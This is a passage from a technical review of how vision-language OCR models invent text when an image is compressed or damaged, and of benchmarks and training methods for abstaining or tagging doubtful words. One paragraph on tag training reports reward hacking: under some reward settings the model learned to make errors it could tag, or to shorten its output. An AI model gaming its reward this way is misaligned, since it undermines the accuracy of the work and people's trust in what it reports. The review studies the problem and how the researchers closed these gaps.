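Tiny mode gets about 90% of ordinary text right but about 20% of random text. From this gap, Liang and colleagues conclude that most of the accuracy in the compressed modes is "linguistic hallucination". The experiments support part of this conclusion. When visual tokens are scarce, the model relies heavily on the text being predictable and will replace a readable word with a likelier one.

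If a model correctly guesses a word from context, the copy is still correct, so someone who needs the text of an ordinary report still gets it. Wrong guesses are more common with surnames, amounts and reference numbers, where context offers little help. *Glyph* (2025) describes a similar compression system whose developers left random identifiers out of one long-document test because they were so difficult for vision-language models.

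The subtraction behind the claim is also unsound. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a blurred word could equally well be any of five words, and the rest of the sentence rules out four of them. The model then gets every such word right on an ordinary page and one in five right on a page of nonsense. Subtracting the second accuracy from the first credits the context with 80 percentage points, but the context had only four words to rule out because the image had already ruled out thousands.

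Liang and colleagues also asked DeepSeek-OCR multiple-choice questions about the pages, but this test is even less informative. The model scored about 20%, no better than guessing among four options, which they took as a sign that compression destroys meaning. However, it scored only 27.7% when they gave it the exact text, while ordinary language models scored above 90%. Wei and colleagues had never trained it to follow instructions as a chatbot does.

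### Separating the image from the guess

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ZeroSense*, tried to measure the two contributions separately. They split DeepSeek-OCR's accuracy *F* into a part that comes from guessing and a part that comes from reading:

$$F \approx F_{\text{prior}} + \text{OCR}_{\text{raw}} \times K$$

OCR_raw is the model's basic ability to recognise text, and *K* is the share of the text that survives compression. To stop the model from guessing words, the researchers copied the layout and font sizes of real pages and filled them with words to which a language model assigned a very low probability in context, typically less than one in a million. Accuracy on these pages gives the second term, and subtracting it from accuracy on the real pages gives the first. They estimated OCR_raw from pages that people had checked for legibility, assuming it falls linearly as compression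 rises.

As the compression ratio rose from 7.5 to 17.5 on Fox pages, accuracy fell from 95.5% to 81.3% on real text and from 71.7% to 13.3% on unpredictable text. Gao and colleagues put OCR_raw at 46% for the higher ratio and concluded that only 27.4% of the text was preserved.

The two accuracy curves are the useful result. The estimate of surviving text is much less reliable, because the formula adds the two contributions as if they were independent, and because OCR_raw falls with compression and so accounts for some of the loss that *K* should measure. On OmniDocBench, a more varied set of documents, dividing the two published figures at a ratio of 7.5 (40.4% by 39.5%) implies that 102% of the text survived. Gao and colleagues report 97.1%, and they give two different end-to-end accuracies for that setting, 89.2% and 77.4%.

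A smaller experiment in the same paper avoids most of these problems. Gao and colleagues cut the individual words out of 1,478 document images and moved them to other places on the page where they would fit. The words keep their spelling and letter shapes, so tokenisation stays the same and only the order stops making sense.

| Compression ratio | Precision, original order | Precision, shuffled order | Points lost |
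|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 97.4% | 97.4% | 0.0 |
| 5 | 97.0% | 96.2% | 0.8 |
| 7.5 | 95.6% | 92.5% | 3.1 |
| 10 | 92.8% | 86.3% | 6.5 |
| 12.5 | 88.0% | 77.6% | 10.4 |
| 15 | 80.8% | 66.1% | 14.7 |
| 17.5 | 70.5% | 51.9% | 18.6 |

Gao and colleagues consider this method too mild, because shuffled text still contains ordinary words that a model can guess from a few letters, so it gives a lower estimate of how much the model relies on language. But the steady increase from zero is the best evidence that reliance on context grows with compression, because cutting and pasting alone evidently does no harm at a compression ratio of 2.5. At a ratio of 17.5, about a quarter of the correct output depended on word order, which is a large share but well short of "most".

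### Changing only the vision encoder

*Optical Context Compression Is Just (Bad) Autoencoding* (2025) compared DeepSeek-OCR's encoder with two simpler ways of compressing text into fewer vectors, one of which only takes averages and has no learned parameters. At equal compression, a model could reconstruct the text at least as well with either method as with DeepSeek-OCR's encoder. High precision at tenfold compression therefore doesn't show that images are an especially good way to store text.

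*MonkeyOCRv2* compares several frozen vision encoders by connecting each to the same 1.7-billion-parameter language model. It trains each combination on the same data and averages the scores on eight benchmarks of questions about documents.

| Vision encoder | Average visual tokens per image | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP-B | 196 | 16.0 |
| SigLIP 2-B | 825 | 24.9 |
| SAM-B | 4,096 | 25.2 |
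| OpenVision-B | 2,304 | 44.0 |
| MonkeyOCRv2-B | 1,082 | 57.2 |

SAM, an encoder for outlining objects in photographs, used almost four times as many tokens as MonkeyOCRv2 and scored less than half as high. The encoders also differ in input size, and CLIP shrinks every page to 224 pixels, so we can't attribute the whole gap to training. The scores also measure answers to questions, which a model can get right without copying every letter. DeepSeek-OCR's encoder began as SAM and CLIP networks, but Wei and colleagues trained it further on documents, so these low scores don't apply to it.

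A second experiment compares models that differ even less. MonkeyOCRv2 trained the same small encoder with and without the image-reconstruction task that had helped on CHAOS-Bench, then tested complete transcription models on coherent and scrambled text while reducing the resolution from 1,288 to 448. At the lowest resolution, the reconstruction training raised accuracy on scrambled text from 55.4% to 72.1%, but on coherent text only from 84.7% to 87.4%. The gain on coherent text was smaller because the language model was already making up for the weaker encoder.

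The gap between coherent and scrambled text shrank from 29.3 to 15.3 points. For PaddleOCR-VL-1.5, an OCR-specialised VLM with different training, the gap grew from 3.6 points at full resolution to 31.0 at the lowest resolution. The MonkeyOCRv2 developers acknowledge that scrambled text is also unfamiliar and awkward to tokenise, but that can't explain the difference between their two versions, which read the same pages and have the same language model design.

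Even with a better encoder, models still silently correct most altered words. *HunyuanOCR-1.5* (2026), which introduced CHAOS-Bench, reported that its model preserved 14% of the altered words, the best result in its comparison. The larger MonkeyOCRv2 model later preserved 17.9%, compared with 6.3% for DeepSeek-OCR-2.

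## Blurred and hidden text: models that guess instead of leaving a gap

Unlike compression, which hides words only from the model, a stain or heavy blur can hide them from people too. A faithful copy then has to leave a gap, but models often guess instead. *Seeing is Believing?* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows a food label on which damage hides one digit of the carbohydrate content, leaving "5", a gap and ".1g". A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters read it as "54.1g". Other digits would have fitted equally well, and readers can't tell from the answer that the 4 was a guess.

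Models sometimes respond to damaged text with excess output rather than a plausible guess. In *Can OCR-VLMs Read Devanagari?* (2026), blur raised DeepSeek-OCR's character error rate from 3.6% to 111.8% because its output on a few pages was much longer than the printed text.

### Why training rewards a guess

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compare language models to students sitting an exam that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. Suppose a digit is hidden and the model's best guess has a 30% chance of being right. The blank earns 0. The guess earns, on average,

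$$0.3 \times 1 + 0.7 \times 0 = 0.3$$

If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer or a blank earns zero, any guess with a chance of being right scores higher on average than a blank. If a wrong answer instead loses one point, a guess with a 30% chance of being right averages 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 points, which is worse than leaving a blank. The two score the same on average when the penalty is 0.3 / 0.7, or about 0.43 points.

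Kalai and colleagues turn this into a general rule. If a model should answer only when it is at least *t* likely to be right, a wrong answer must lose *t* / (1 − *t*) points. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 points for 75% and 9 points for 90%. They propose stating the threshold in the instructions of ordinary benchmarks. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know".

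Their argument is about chatbots that answer questions, but the usual OCR scores have the same flaw. Suppose a stain hides the word "problem" and the model can do one of three things:

- It writes "program", which is three edits away from the correct word.
- It leaves the word out, which costs seven edits.
- It writes "[illegible]", which costs eight.

The wrong guess therefore gets the best CER and the explicit marker the worst. WER counts one error in each case, but a correct guess adds no error, so guessing is still the best policy.

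Training labels can teach the same habit. If a developer blurs a page to make training harder but keeps the full text as the label, the model learns to write words it cannot see. This helps when the rest of the sentence determines the word, but not when the hidden text is an account number, which has no pattern to learn, like the birthdays Kalai and colleagues use as an example. According to He and colleagues, few training sets label which characters are unreadable, and developers mostly assume clean images when they teach a model to follow instructions.

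### KIE-HVQA: labelling what can still be read

He and colleagues, most of them at the Chinese company ByteDance, built a test called KIE-HVQA for this situation. It has 400 questions about documents such as identity cards, receipts and invoices. They come from OCRBench, WildReceipt (a collection of photographed receipts) and identity cards that the researchers generated with fictional details.

To score a gap, the researchers need to know which characters a reader could still make out. In the published version, He and colleagues describe how they labelled the OCRBench images:

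1. A detection model finds the position of each character in the answer.
2. A program degrades those positions at random. Across the benchmark, the damage includes blur, covering and low contrast.
3. GPT-4o and the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL each look at a crop of every damaged character and judge whether it is visible.
4. A person settles the cases where the two models disagree.

Cropping stops the judging models from using the rest of the word to work out a letter. However, nobody reviews a character when both models make the same mistake.

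Each character belongs to one of three classes: clear, damaged but recognisable, or unrecognisable. He et al. give the example of the word "Beautiful" with the "e" partly covered and the "ti" completely hidden. The model should mark the "e" as partly covered but keep it in the final reading, and leave a space for the "ti".

They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL to do this in two stages. The first was supervised fine-tuning on images of damaged words, together with written reasoning about what was visible. The second used GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), the reinforcement learning method that had also improved scores on CHAOS-Bench. In GRPO, the model writes several answers to the same question, and a rule gives each answer a reward *r*. The method then compares each reward with the rest of the group:

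$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

For four answers with rewards of 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.3, the values of *A* are +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Training makes the first answer more likely and the last less likely. It doesn't need a reference answer to imitate, so the researchers can reward any behaviour they can score by rule.

The reward here is a weighted sum of three edit-distance similarities, for the clear characters, the damaged characters and the final reading. The correct final reading has a space in place of each unrecognisable character, so inventing a letter there lowers the reward. The benchmark reports the same three scores and their average.

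| Model | Clear characters | Damaged characters | Final reading | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL (32 billion parameters) | 16.6 | 32.8 | 17.0 | 22.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.8 | 33.7 | 26.2 | 26.6 |
| GPT-4o (November 2024 version) | 22.8 | 36.1 | 31.7 | 30.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36.9 | 34.6 | 33.5 | 35.0 |
| Trained model, supervised stage only | 49.7 | 57.3 | 49.7 | 52.2 |
| Trained model, both stages | 55.5 | 61.3 | 57.4 | 58.1 |

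The trained model beat GPT-4o by about 28 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the others, by 23. All the commercial models are from 2024 or 2025, so the table is weak evidence of how current ones behave.

The gap also reflects more than hallucination. GPT-4o scored only 22.8 on perfectly clear characters, but it cannot be that bad at reading clear text, because it got 163 of 200 questions right on a standard OCRBench task of finding information in documents. More likely, it did not sort characters into the classes the benchmark requires, which the trained model had practised. The supervised stage alone raised the score to 52.2, so much of the gain probably came from learning what kind of answer to give. Part of WildReceipt was also in the training data, which may help explain why the advantage over GPT-4o was 31 points on receipts but only 14.5 on the identity cards.

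The training did little harm to ordinary reading. On 600 questions from three standard OCRBench tasks, the trained model got 542 right and the original Qwen model got 544.

When He and colleagues rewarded only the clear characters, the model's score on damaged characters fell to 44.2, 13 points below its level after the supervised stage. With all three rewards, the score was 61.3. Rewarding accuracy on legible text alone thus undid some of what the model had learned about damage.

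### More invention for numbers than for words

Hwang, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *Perceptual Hallucination in Vision–Language Models*, tested more models with a larger benchmark called DocHallu. It covers three tasks and contains 2,671 pairs of document images, each made up of an original and a damaged copy. When the evidence was damaged or missing, every model sometimes gave information as if it had seen it. This happened more often with numbers than with words.

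As with compressed pages, the likely reason is that the surrounding text rarely determines a number. Numbers are also usually what people need from an invoice.

Because each damaged image has an intact version, Hwang and colleagues could use activation patching. This means running a model on two inputs, copying the internal activity at one point in the network from one run into the other, and checking whether the output changes. They found that the hallucinations were strongly associated with errors that arise in the vision encoder and can grow as the decoder writes the text.

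It is not surprising that the encoder stands out, because damage to the image enters the network there, and activity copied from the intact page would carry the missing characters with it. The result shows where the information was lost, but not why the model writes a number instead of reporting the gap. Even a better encoder cannot recover a digit hidden by an ink blot, so the decision to abstain has to come from later in the system.

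Hwang and colleagues also had a language model check the output and filter out suspect content, which cut users' exposure to hallucinations by 36% on average and by up to 88%. Judging the filter requires knowing how much correct content it removes, since a filter that deleted everything would cut exposure by 100%.

### Tagging the doubtful words

Guan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching VLMs to Admit Uncertainty in OCR from Lossy Visual Inputs*, let the model guess but train it to put tags around passages it may have got wrong, so the reader gets a complete transcript and can see which words to check. Paper Notes, a website that summarises research papers, describes the rules and rewards used in training in detail.

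A word needs a tag if the model gets it wrong, whether or not the page is legible. A blurred word that the model completes correctly needs no tag. KIE-HVQA follows the opposite rule. He et al. count it as a failure that GPT-4o read a sodium content of "224mg" correctly without noting that the middle digit was partly covered.

Guan and colleagues' rule is easier to apply because it requires only the correct text, not a judgment about how visible each character is. It suits someone who wants as few wrong words as possible, but it doesn't mark correct words that the page no longer shows, which are still reconstructions to a lawyer or an archivist.

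The rule turns tagging into a detection task. Precision is the share of tagged words that are wrong, recall is the share of wrong words that have a tag, and F1 combines the two. If the model omits text right next to a tagged passage, the omission counts as tagged.

Training again has two stages, because an untrained model almost never places tags well and reinforcement learning then has little to reinforce. Without the first stage, the F1 stayed at 0.009. For that stage, the researchers ran the original model on damaged pages, compared its output with the correct text, inserted tags around its mistakes and fine-tuned it on the result. They mixed in clean pages with correct text to protect its accuracy.

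Then came GRPO, with this reward:

$$R = \max\{0,\ (1-e) + \lambda\,\eta\,e\,F_\beta\}$$

Here *e* is the error rate of the transcript and *F*<sub>β</sub> is the score for the tags. With β set to 0.5, precision counts for more than recall. The factor λ is 0.9, and η is normally 1. The first term rewards accuracy, and the second restores part of the reward lost to errors if the tags are in the right places.

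For a passage of 100 words of which 20 are wrong, the reward works out as follows.

| What the model tags | Precision | Recall | Tag score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 0 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Every word | 0.20 | 1 | 0.24 | 0.84 |
| Half of the wrong words, nothing else | 1 | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| Exactly the 20 wrong words | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.98 |

Tagging everything earns slightly more than tagging nothing, but much less than tagging a few words correctly. The low β explains much of this. When the researchers raised it to 1.2 to give recall more weight, precision dropped sharply and F1 fell to 0.558.

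The other two settings stop the model from exploiting the reward. If λ were 1, a transcript full of mistakes with perfect tags would score as high as a perfect transcript. In a run with λ = 1, F1 rose to 0.811 but accuracy fell to 76.7%, because the model had learned to make errors that it could tag. With λ below 1, each extra error lowers the reward even if the tags are perfect. The factor η halves the tag reward when the lengths of the output and the correct text differ by too much. Without it, the model learned to shorten its output, because omissions next to a tag counted as tagged.

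Guan and colleagues tested the result on Blur-OCR, a set of 2,048 images of book text from Project Gutenberg with artificial blur, noise, low resolution and covered areas. They used another 107,520 similar images for training.

| System | F1 for tagging wrong words | Word accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.039 | 73.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.163 | 82.6% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.205 | 73.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, tags from its own token probabilities | 0.410 | 84.0% |
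| Five models compared with one another | 0.491 | 82.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B after tag training | 0.685 | 83.9% |

The trained model kept its accuracy and was far better at finding its own errors. The commercial models had not been trained on tags in the same way, so their low F1 scores partly reflect an unfamiliar task, as in KIE-HVQA.

With an F1 of 0.685, the model still made many mistakes in tagging wrong words. Its recall was 0.62, which implies a precision of about 0.77. On a 300-word page with 48 wrong words, it would tag about 30 of the wrong words and 9 correct ones. A proofreader who checked only the tagged words would miss the other 18 errors.

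Testing on these books may make the method look better than it is. Models have probably seen much of Project Gutenberg in training, so they can complete a blurred line from memory, and under Guan and colleagues' rule a correct completion needs no tag. Memory would help less with private letters and invoices.

### What a model's own probabilities reveal

A simpler way to find doubtful words is to use the probabilities that the model already computes. This works well if the model is calibrated, meaning that about 90% of the words to which it gives a probability of 90% are right. The system can then follow the rule of Kalai and colleagues by leaving out any word whose probability is below the threshold.

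Even poorly calibrated probabilities can help if they are higher for right answers than for wrong ones. The usual measure of this is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance.

*Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (Ferdous, 2026) compares token probabilities with the confidence models state when asked. Two small models answered multiple-choice questions about 100 food photographs that Ferdous had darkened, blurred or otherwise damaged. One, Qwen2-VL-2B, stated an average confidence between 0.87 and 0.90 under every condition, even when only 22% of its answers were right. Under the strongest glare, where it gave 13 wrong answers, its token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.91 and its stated confidence 0.69. Under the strongest motion blur, where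 it gave 7 wrong answers, the figures were 0.96 and 0.57. Some of the paper's other comparisons rest on a single wrong answer, so they are weak evidence.

Both signals failed in severe darkness, where abstention mattered most. Accuracy fell from 99% to 22%, but the average token probability fell by only 0.057, and its AUROC dropped to 0.62. *Know What You do Not Know* reports a similar weakness in larger models. The confidence stated by the three commercial VLMs it tested became less reliable as the image damage increased.

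Copying text adds a difficulty that food photographs do not have, because the surrounding words also affect each token's probability. If a stain hides "problem" in "We need to solve this problem", the model may give that word a probability of 90% from the rest of the sentence alone. That probability is justified because the guess is probably right, but it does not mean the word is visible.

A hidden digit should be easier to catch. If all ten digits are equally likely, each has a probability of 10%, and the decoder still writes one of them because it has to write something. Entropy measures how widely the probability is spread:

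$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Entropy is 3.3 bits for ten equally likely digits, and 0.8 bits if one digit has a 90% probability and the others share the rest equally. *Entropy Heat-Mapping* (2025) uses entropy to find errors in transcripts by GPT models, mainly of mathematics, by sliding a window along the output to find high-entropy stretches. On Blur-OCR, an entropy rule for Qwen2.5-VL-7B had an F1 of 0.410 (see the table above), so entropy is a useful signal but much weaker than trained tags.

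### Detectors that read the internal state

In *Reading Between the Lines*, Yao, Kulshrestha and colleagues (2025), a different group from the one behind PAR, looked for a better signal inside the network. They left the VLM unchanged and trained probes, small networks that predict from the VLM's internal activity whether its answer is right.

Their best probe averages each layer's activity vectors over the tokens of the answer. For each layer, a separate small network learns to predict from that average whether the answer is right, using answers that the researchers have already graded. The five networks that predict best on held-out data then vote on whether to give the answer or abstain.

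Yao and colleagues tested this on two open models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Gemma3-12B, with four sets of questions about text in images and videos. On three of the four sets, the signal was strongest in the middle layers and weaker near the output. This fits Shu and colleagues' finding that some intermediate layers favour the correct token even when the model writes the wrong one.

The probes were compared with several simpler methods. Self-consistency has the model answer five times and measures how similar the answers are, character by character. A guess at a hidden digit is likely to vary, but this method should miss a guess that the sentence strongly suggests, because the model will repeat it every time. Another method trains a copy of the VLM to judge answers as true or false.

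The simplest remedy is to instruct the model to answer "I don't know" when uncertain. Qwen2.5-VL-7B almost never gave that answer on any of the four sets. *Are Vision Language Models Robust to Classic Uncertainty Challenges?* found that such an instruction helped a great deal with natural images but not with specialised ones, so its value seems to depend on the model and the type of image.

### Coverage against error

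Any method that abstains gives up some right answers to avoid wrong ones. Coverage is the share of questions the system answers, and the error rate is the share of those answers that are wrong. A stricter confidence threshold lowers both, provided that confidence is a useful signal of correctness. Yao and colleagues' scores for Qwen2.5-VL-7B on OCRBench v2 imply the following results per 100 questions, with partial credit counted as a fraction of a right answer.

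| Method | Answered | Right | Wrong | Score if an error costs 1 point | Score if an error costs 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Told to say "I don't know" if uncertain | 100 | 42 | 58 | −16 | −133 |
| Stated confidence | 29 | 16 | 13 | 4 | −22 |
| Token probability | 23 | 17 | 6 | 11 | −2 |
| Self-consistency | 16 | 14 | 2 | 12 | 8 |
| Trained VLM judge | 41 | 31 | 10 | 21 | 1 |
| Probes on internal activity | 41 | 32 | 9 | 23 | 5 |

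The probes kept 32 of the 42 available right answers and let through 9 of the 58 wrong ones. Token probability kept only 17 right answers and let through 6 wrong ones. If a right answer earns one point and an error loses one, the probes are the best method in the table. If an error loses three, self-consistency is best because it rarely answers. If an error loses nine, as for a user who wants 90% certainty, every method scores below zero and the user would do better with no answers at all. A stricter threshold might change that, but the table gives only one setting for each method.

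A probe's accuracy also depends on its training data. Yao and colleagues measured how often each method correctly chose whether to answer or abstain. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, probes trained on OCRBench v2 were right 79% of the time on that set and 67% on the other three. Probes trained on a smaller set of charts, maps and web pages were right only 54% of the time on other sets, compared with 68% for self-consistency. Using a probe on an archive would probably require a few thousand graded answers from similar documents.

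All of these methods make one decision for each short answer. If a system instead checks each word on a page separately, even a small rate of false alarms produces many gaps. At a rate of 5%, a perfect transcript of a 600-word page would lose 30 correct words.

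## Ancient Greek and Arabic editions: how much each character depends on the image

A model that saw few examples of a script in training may be unable to read its letters even on a perfect scan. The image then provides weak evidence, as it does when a stain has removed letters from the page.

Models rarely leave a gap when they cannot read the text. In *GlotOCR Bench*, Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues (2026) rendered short texts in 158 scripts and asked 14 models to transcribe them. On Latin script, between 76% and 95% of each model's transcripts had a character error rate of 5% or less. On the 148 scripts that are rarest on the web, the best models reached only 7.7%. Averaged over all the scripts, 68% of the outputs were in a different script from the one on the page, and only 6% were empty. Models often substituted a better-known related script, such as Arabic for Syriac or Greek for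 Coptic. The researchers also told GPT-4.1 the language, the script and the exact set of characters in the image. Its score stayed the same for 125 of 149 scripts, so choosing the wrong script does not fully explain the errors.

Greek and Arabic belong to a middle group of nine scripts that models can read, but less reliably than Latin. In Arabic, models usually produce the right script but the wrong letters, because many letters differ only in their dots. Ancient Greek uses accents and breathing marks that modern Greek has mostly dropped, and *Ancient Greek to Modern Greek Machine Translation* (2026) notes that these characters are largely absent from the text used to train multilingual models.

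Karamolegkou and colleagues, at the French research institute Inria, compared five open-weight VLMs with two traditional systems on printed editions in Ancient Greek and Arabic. The Greek test has 90 scanned pages from 30 works, and the VLMs transcribed whole pages. The Arabic test has 140 pages from 15 books, and each system transcribed one line at a time, about 3,200 lines in all.

Of the two traditional systems, Kraken had been trained on similar books in both languages, while Tesseract had been trained mostly on synthetic or modern print. Angleraud, Karamolegkou and colleagues trained the Greek version of Kraken on about 185,000 synthetic pages and then on 60 real scans from the same collection as the test pages (*Structure-Aware Text Recognition for Ancient Greek Critical Editions*, 2026).

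### Equal error rates, different copies

| System | Type | Greek CER | Greek WER | Arabic CER | Arabic WER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kraken | Traditional | 4.1% | 11.7% | 3.1% | 18.2% |
| Tesseract | Traditional | 7.5% | 23.7% | 24.6% | 77.8% |
| LightOnOCR-1B | OCR-specialised | 4.1% | 17.8% | 15.4% | 57.1% |
| olmOCR-2-7B | OCR-specialised | 6.4% | 26.3% | 10.5% | 43.8% |
| DeepSeek-OCR | OCR-specialised | 6.7% | 26.2% | 20.8% | 66.7% |
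| Qwen3-VL-8B | General | 5.1% | 22.3% | 11.3% | 44.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | General | 8.0% | 34.0% | 17.6% | 60.0% |

These figures are medians, and the Greek and Arabic results can't be compared with each other because the researchers scored pages for one language and lines for the other. Within each language, the type of system doesn't reliably predict accuracy. Kraken is the most accurate in Arabic and ties with LightOnOCR-1B for first in Greek, but Tesseract is worse than four of the five VLMs in Greek and all five in Arabic. Training on similar books seems to matter more than whether the system contains a language model.

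Kraken and LightOnOCR-1B tie in Greek, but they differ greatly for anyone who has to proofread the result. Kraken copied 53% of the Greek lines without an error and LightOnOCR-1B 27%, because Kraken's errors cluster on fewer lines. Nearly a third of the errors counted against Kraken are text such as page numbers and running heads, which it mostly read correctly but the reference leaves out. Without that category, Kraken made about 77 errors per 1,000 words and LightOnOCR-1B about 128.

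Accents account for much of the remaining gap. They make up 37% to 57% of the VLMs' errors in Greek, compared with 16% to 17% for the traditional systems. If the scoring ignores accents and breathings, the CER of Qwen3-VL-2B falls from 8.0% to 4.0%.

### Loops, markup and real words

Only the VLMs produced markup, letters from the wrong script and repetition loops. LightOnOCR-1B wrote formatting code such as HTML tags on 6.7% of the Greek pages and 2.5% of the Arabic lines. All five VLMs put Latin letters into Arabic lines, at rates from 0.1% to 2.7%. All five also fell into repetition loops on 0.1% to 1.5% of Arabic lines, and olmOCR-2 did so on one Greek page.

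Loops are rare but cause very large errors. LightOnOCR-1B looped on 49 Arabic lines, with an average CER of 6,894%. These lines alone raise its average CER over the whole test from 234% to 335%, while its median is 15.4%.

The VLMs' wrong words were also more likely to be real words. Karamolegkou and colleagues took every word in which a system had changed at least one letter and looked up the output in a word list. In Arabic, 44.5% of the VLMs' wrong words were real, compared with 21.9% for Kraken and 34.3% for Tesseract. In Greek, the figures were 27.2% for the VLMs, 17.1% for Kraken and 21.2% for Tesseract.

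The researchers repeated the Arabic comparison on the 946 words that every system got wrong, because a system that misreads only the hardest words might produce a different mix. The order stayed the same. The Greek results are less uniform. LightOnOCR-1B produced real words in only 16.3% of cases, fewer than either traditional system, while olmOCR-2 and Qwen3-VL-8B did so in 32.2%. All the Greek rates are probably too low, because the Greek word list has only about 20,000 entries, which is few for a language with so many inflected forms.

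### Pages of nonsense Greek and Arabic

A real word in the wrong place could be a misreading that produced a dictionary word by chance. To test for the prior more directly, the researchers altered the wording of Greek and Arabic texts and rendered them as new pages, as in the experiments on English, Chinese and Korean misspellings. One set of pages keeps each word intact but changes the word order, while another keeps the spaces but changes the letters. The most extreme version shuffles all the letters of a sentence and preserves only the word lengths.

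The table gives the median number of points that the most extreme version of each change added to the CER.

| System | Word order, Greek | Word order, Arabic | Letters, Greek | Letters, Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kraken | +0.05 | 0.00 | +2.8 | +2.5 |
| Tesseract | −0.01 | −0.38 | +6.1 | +5.7 |
| LightOnOCR-1B | +0.20 | 0.00 | +12.6 | +14.3 |
| DeepSeek-OCR | +0.17 | +1.65 | +12.6 | +23.6 |
| olmOCR-2-7B | +0.62 | +0.79 | +17.1 | +11.3 |
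| Qwen3-VL-8B | +0.44 | +1.24 | +16.9 | +10.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | +0.35 | +1.02 | +42.5 | +26.2 |

In both languages, scrambling the letters harmed every VLM more than it harmed any traditional system. On the real scans, the two groups' results had overlapped. Changing the word order did little harm to any system, which suggests that the VLMs rely much more on learned spelling patterns than on learned grammar here.

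The size of the loss doesn't measure rewriting, though. As with the random strings in FaithC4, the model has no original word to restore. It may write something that looks more like Greek, or it may handle unfamiliar letter sequences badly. Karamolegkou and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities. Arabic letters change shape depending on their neighbours, so moving them also changes their shapes. The researchers measured how many shapes changed on each page, but this didn't consistently predict the loss.

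### Image gain

The researchers then tried to measure, for each token, how much the model's choice depended on the page. They call this quantity image gain. First the model transcribes a page as usual. The researchers then go through its own transcript token by token and record how probable the model found each one, given the image, the instruction and the text so far. They repeat this with the same instruction and the same preceding text but without the image:

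$$G_t = \ln P(y_t \mid x,\ y_1,\dots,y_{t-1}) - \ln P(y_t \mid y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

Here *y*<sub>t</sub> is the token and *x* is the image. Both probabilities also depend on the instruction, which the formula leaves out.

Take the altered Dickens line that ends in "tides". Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model writes "times". It gave that word a probability of 0.95 with the image and 0.90 without it. The gain is

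$$\ln 0.95 - \ln 0.90 \approx 0.05$$

so the model would have written "times" whether or not it could see the page. Now suppose that another model takes the "d" for an "r" and writes "tires", with a probability of 0.60 with the image and 0.0001 without it. The gain is

$$\ln 0.60 - \ln 0.0001 \approx 8.7$$

Both outputs are ordinary English words and both are wrong, but the second model wrote its word because of what it saw.

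A low gain does not by itself indicate an error. Most correct tokens are predictable without the image, and a word that is already 90% probable without it can gain at most 0.11. The researchers therefore compared different kinds of error within the same page. They could do this for only three models, because the method needs a valid run without the image. The Greek medians were as follows.

| Model | Correct tokens | Wrong accent or breathing | Latin letter for a Greek one | Different Greek word |
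|---|---|---|---|---|
| olmOCR-2-7B | 0.68 | 1.40 | 5.67 | 0.17 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 1.12 | 1.88 | 4.10 | 2.04 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.45 | 1.30 | 5.14 | 1.97 |

When olmOCR-2 wrote a different Greek word, the image had typically made that word only about 1.2 times as probable, compared with about 7 times for Qwen3-VL-8B. Within pages, the gain from the image was 0.31 lower for whole-word errors than for accent errors in olmOCR-2, but 0.68 higher in Qwen3-VL-8B. The difference for Qwen3-VL-2B could be due to chance.

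The wrong words in olmOCR-2 had a low gain, as expected if a prior overrides the page. This model also had the largest share of restored spellings among its errors in FaithC4. In Qwen3-VL-8B, wrong words became far more probable when the model was given the page. It seems to use the image but misread it, perhaps because a few recognisable letters suggest the wrong word. Weakening the prior might help olmOCR-2 but could do nothing for Qwen3-VL-8B, which needs to read the letters better. A transcript doesn't show which kind of error occurred.

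The results depend on the script as well as the model. In Arabic, whole-word errors had a lower median gain than accent errors in all three models, including Qwen3-VL-8B, although the researchers report no paired test there. Latin letters in Greek text had a very high gain, so something on the page prompted them. In Arabic text, their gain was close to zero for two of the three models, which suggests that those models had begun producing text they would have written without the image.

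### Banning other scripts

The simplest remedy Karamolegkou and colleagues tried is script masking. Before the model chooses each token, a program rules out all tokens that contain characters outside the target script, apart from punctuation and spaces. It also bans digits, so that the model doesn't copy page numbers.

In Greek, this added between 12.0 and 74.7 points to the median CER and left Qwen3-VL-8B with about two thirds of its characters wrong. In Arabic, it changed the median CER of four of the five VLMs by less than 0.2 points.

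The vocabularies explain part of the difference. The Arabic mask allows 4,197 of Qwen3-VL-2B's tokens and the Greek mask only 769, so the model has to build many Greek words from small fragments. *Krikri* (2025), a report on a Greek language model, found that the general-purpose Llama 3.1 tokenizer needs an average of 2.73 tokens per Greek word and 1.33 per English word. DeepSeek-OCR does not fit this explanation. Its share of Arabic tokens is about as large as the other models', yet the Arabic mask added 79.2 points to its CER, and it was the least affected model in Greek.

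There were also few errors for masking to correct. Errors such as writing the name Παῦλος as "ΠάULO", half in Latin letters, make up 0.2% to 3.5% of the VLMs' errors in Greek and almost none of their errors in Arabic.

### Subtracting the prior

Contrastive decoding aims to reduce the influence of the model's prior about which text is likely. The model computes its next-token scores twice, once with the original image and once with a degraded image or none. The second set mostly reflects the prior, so the method subtracts some of it from the first.

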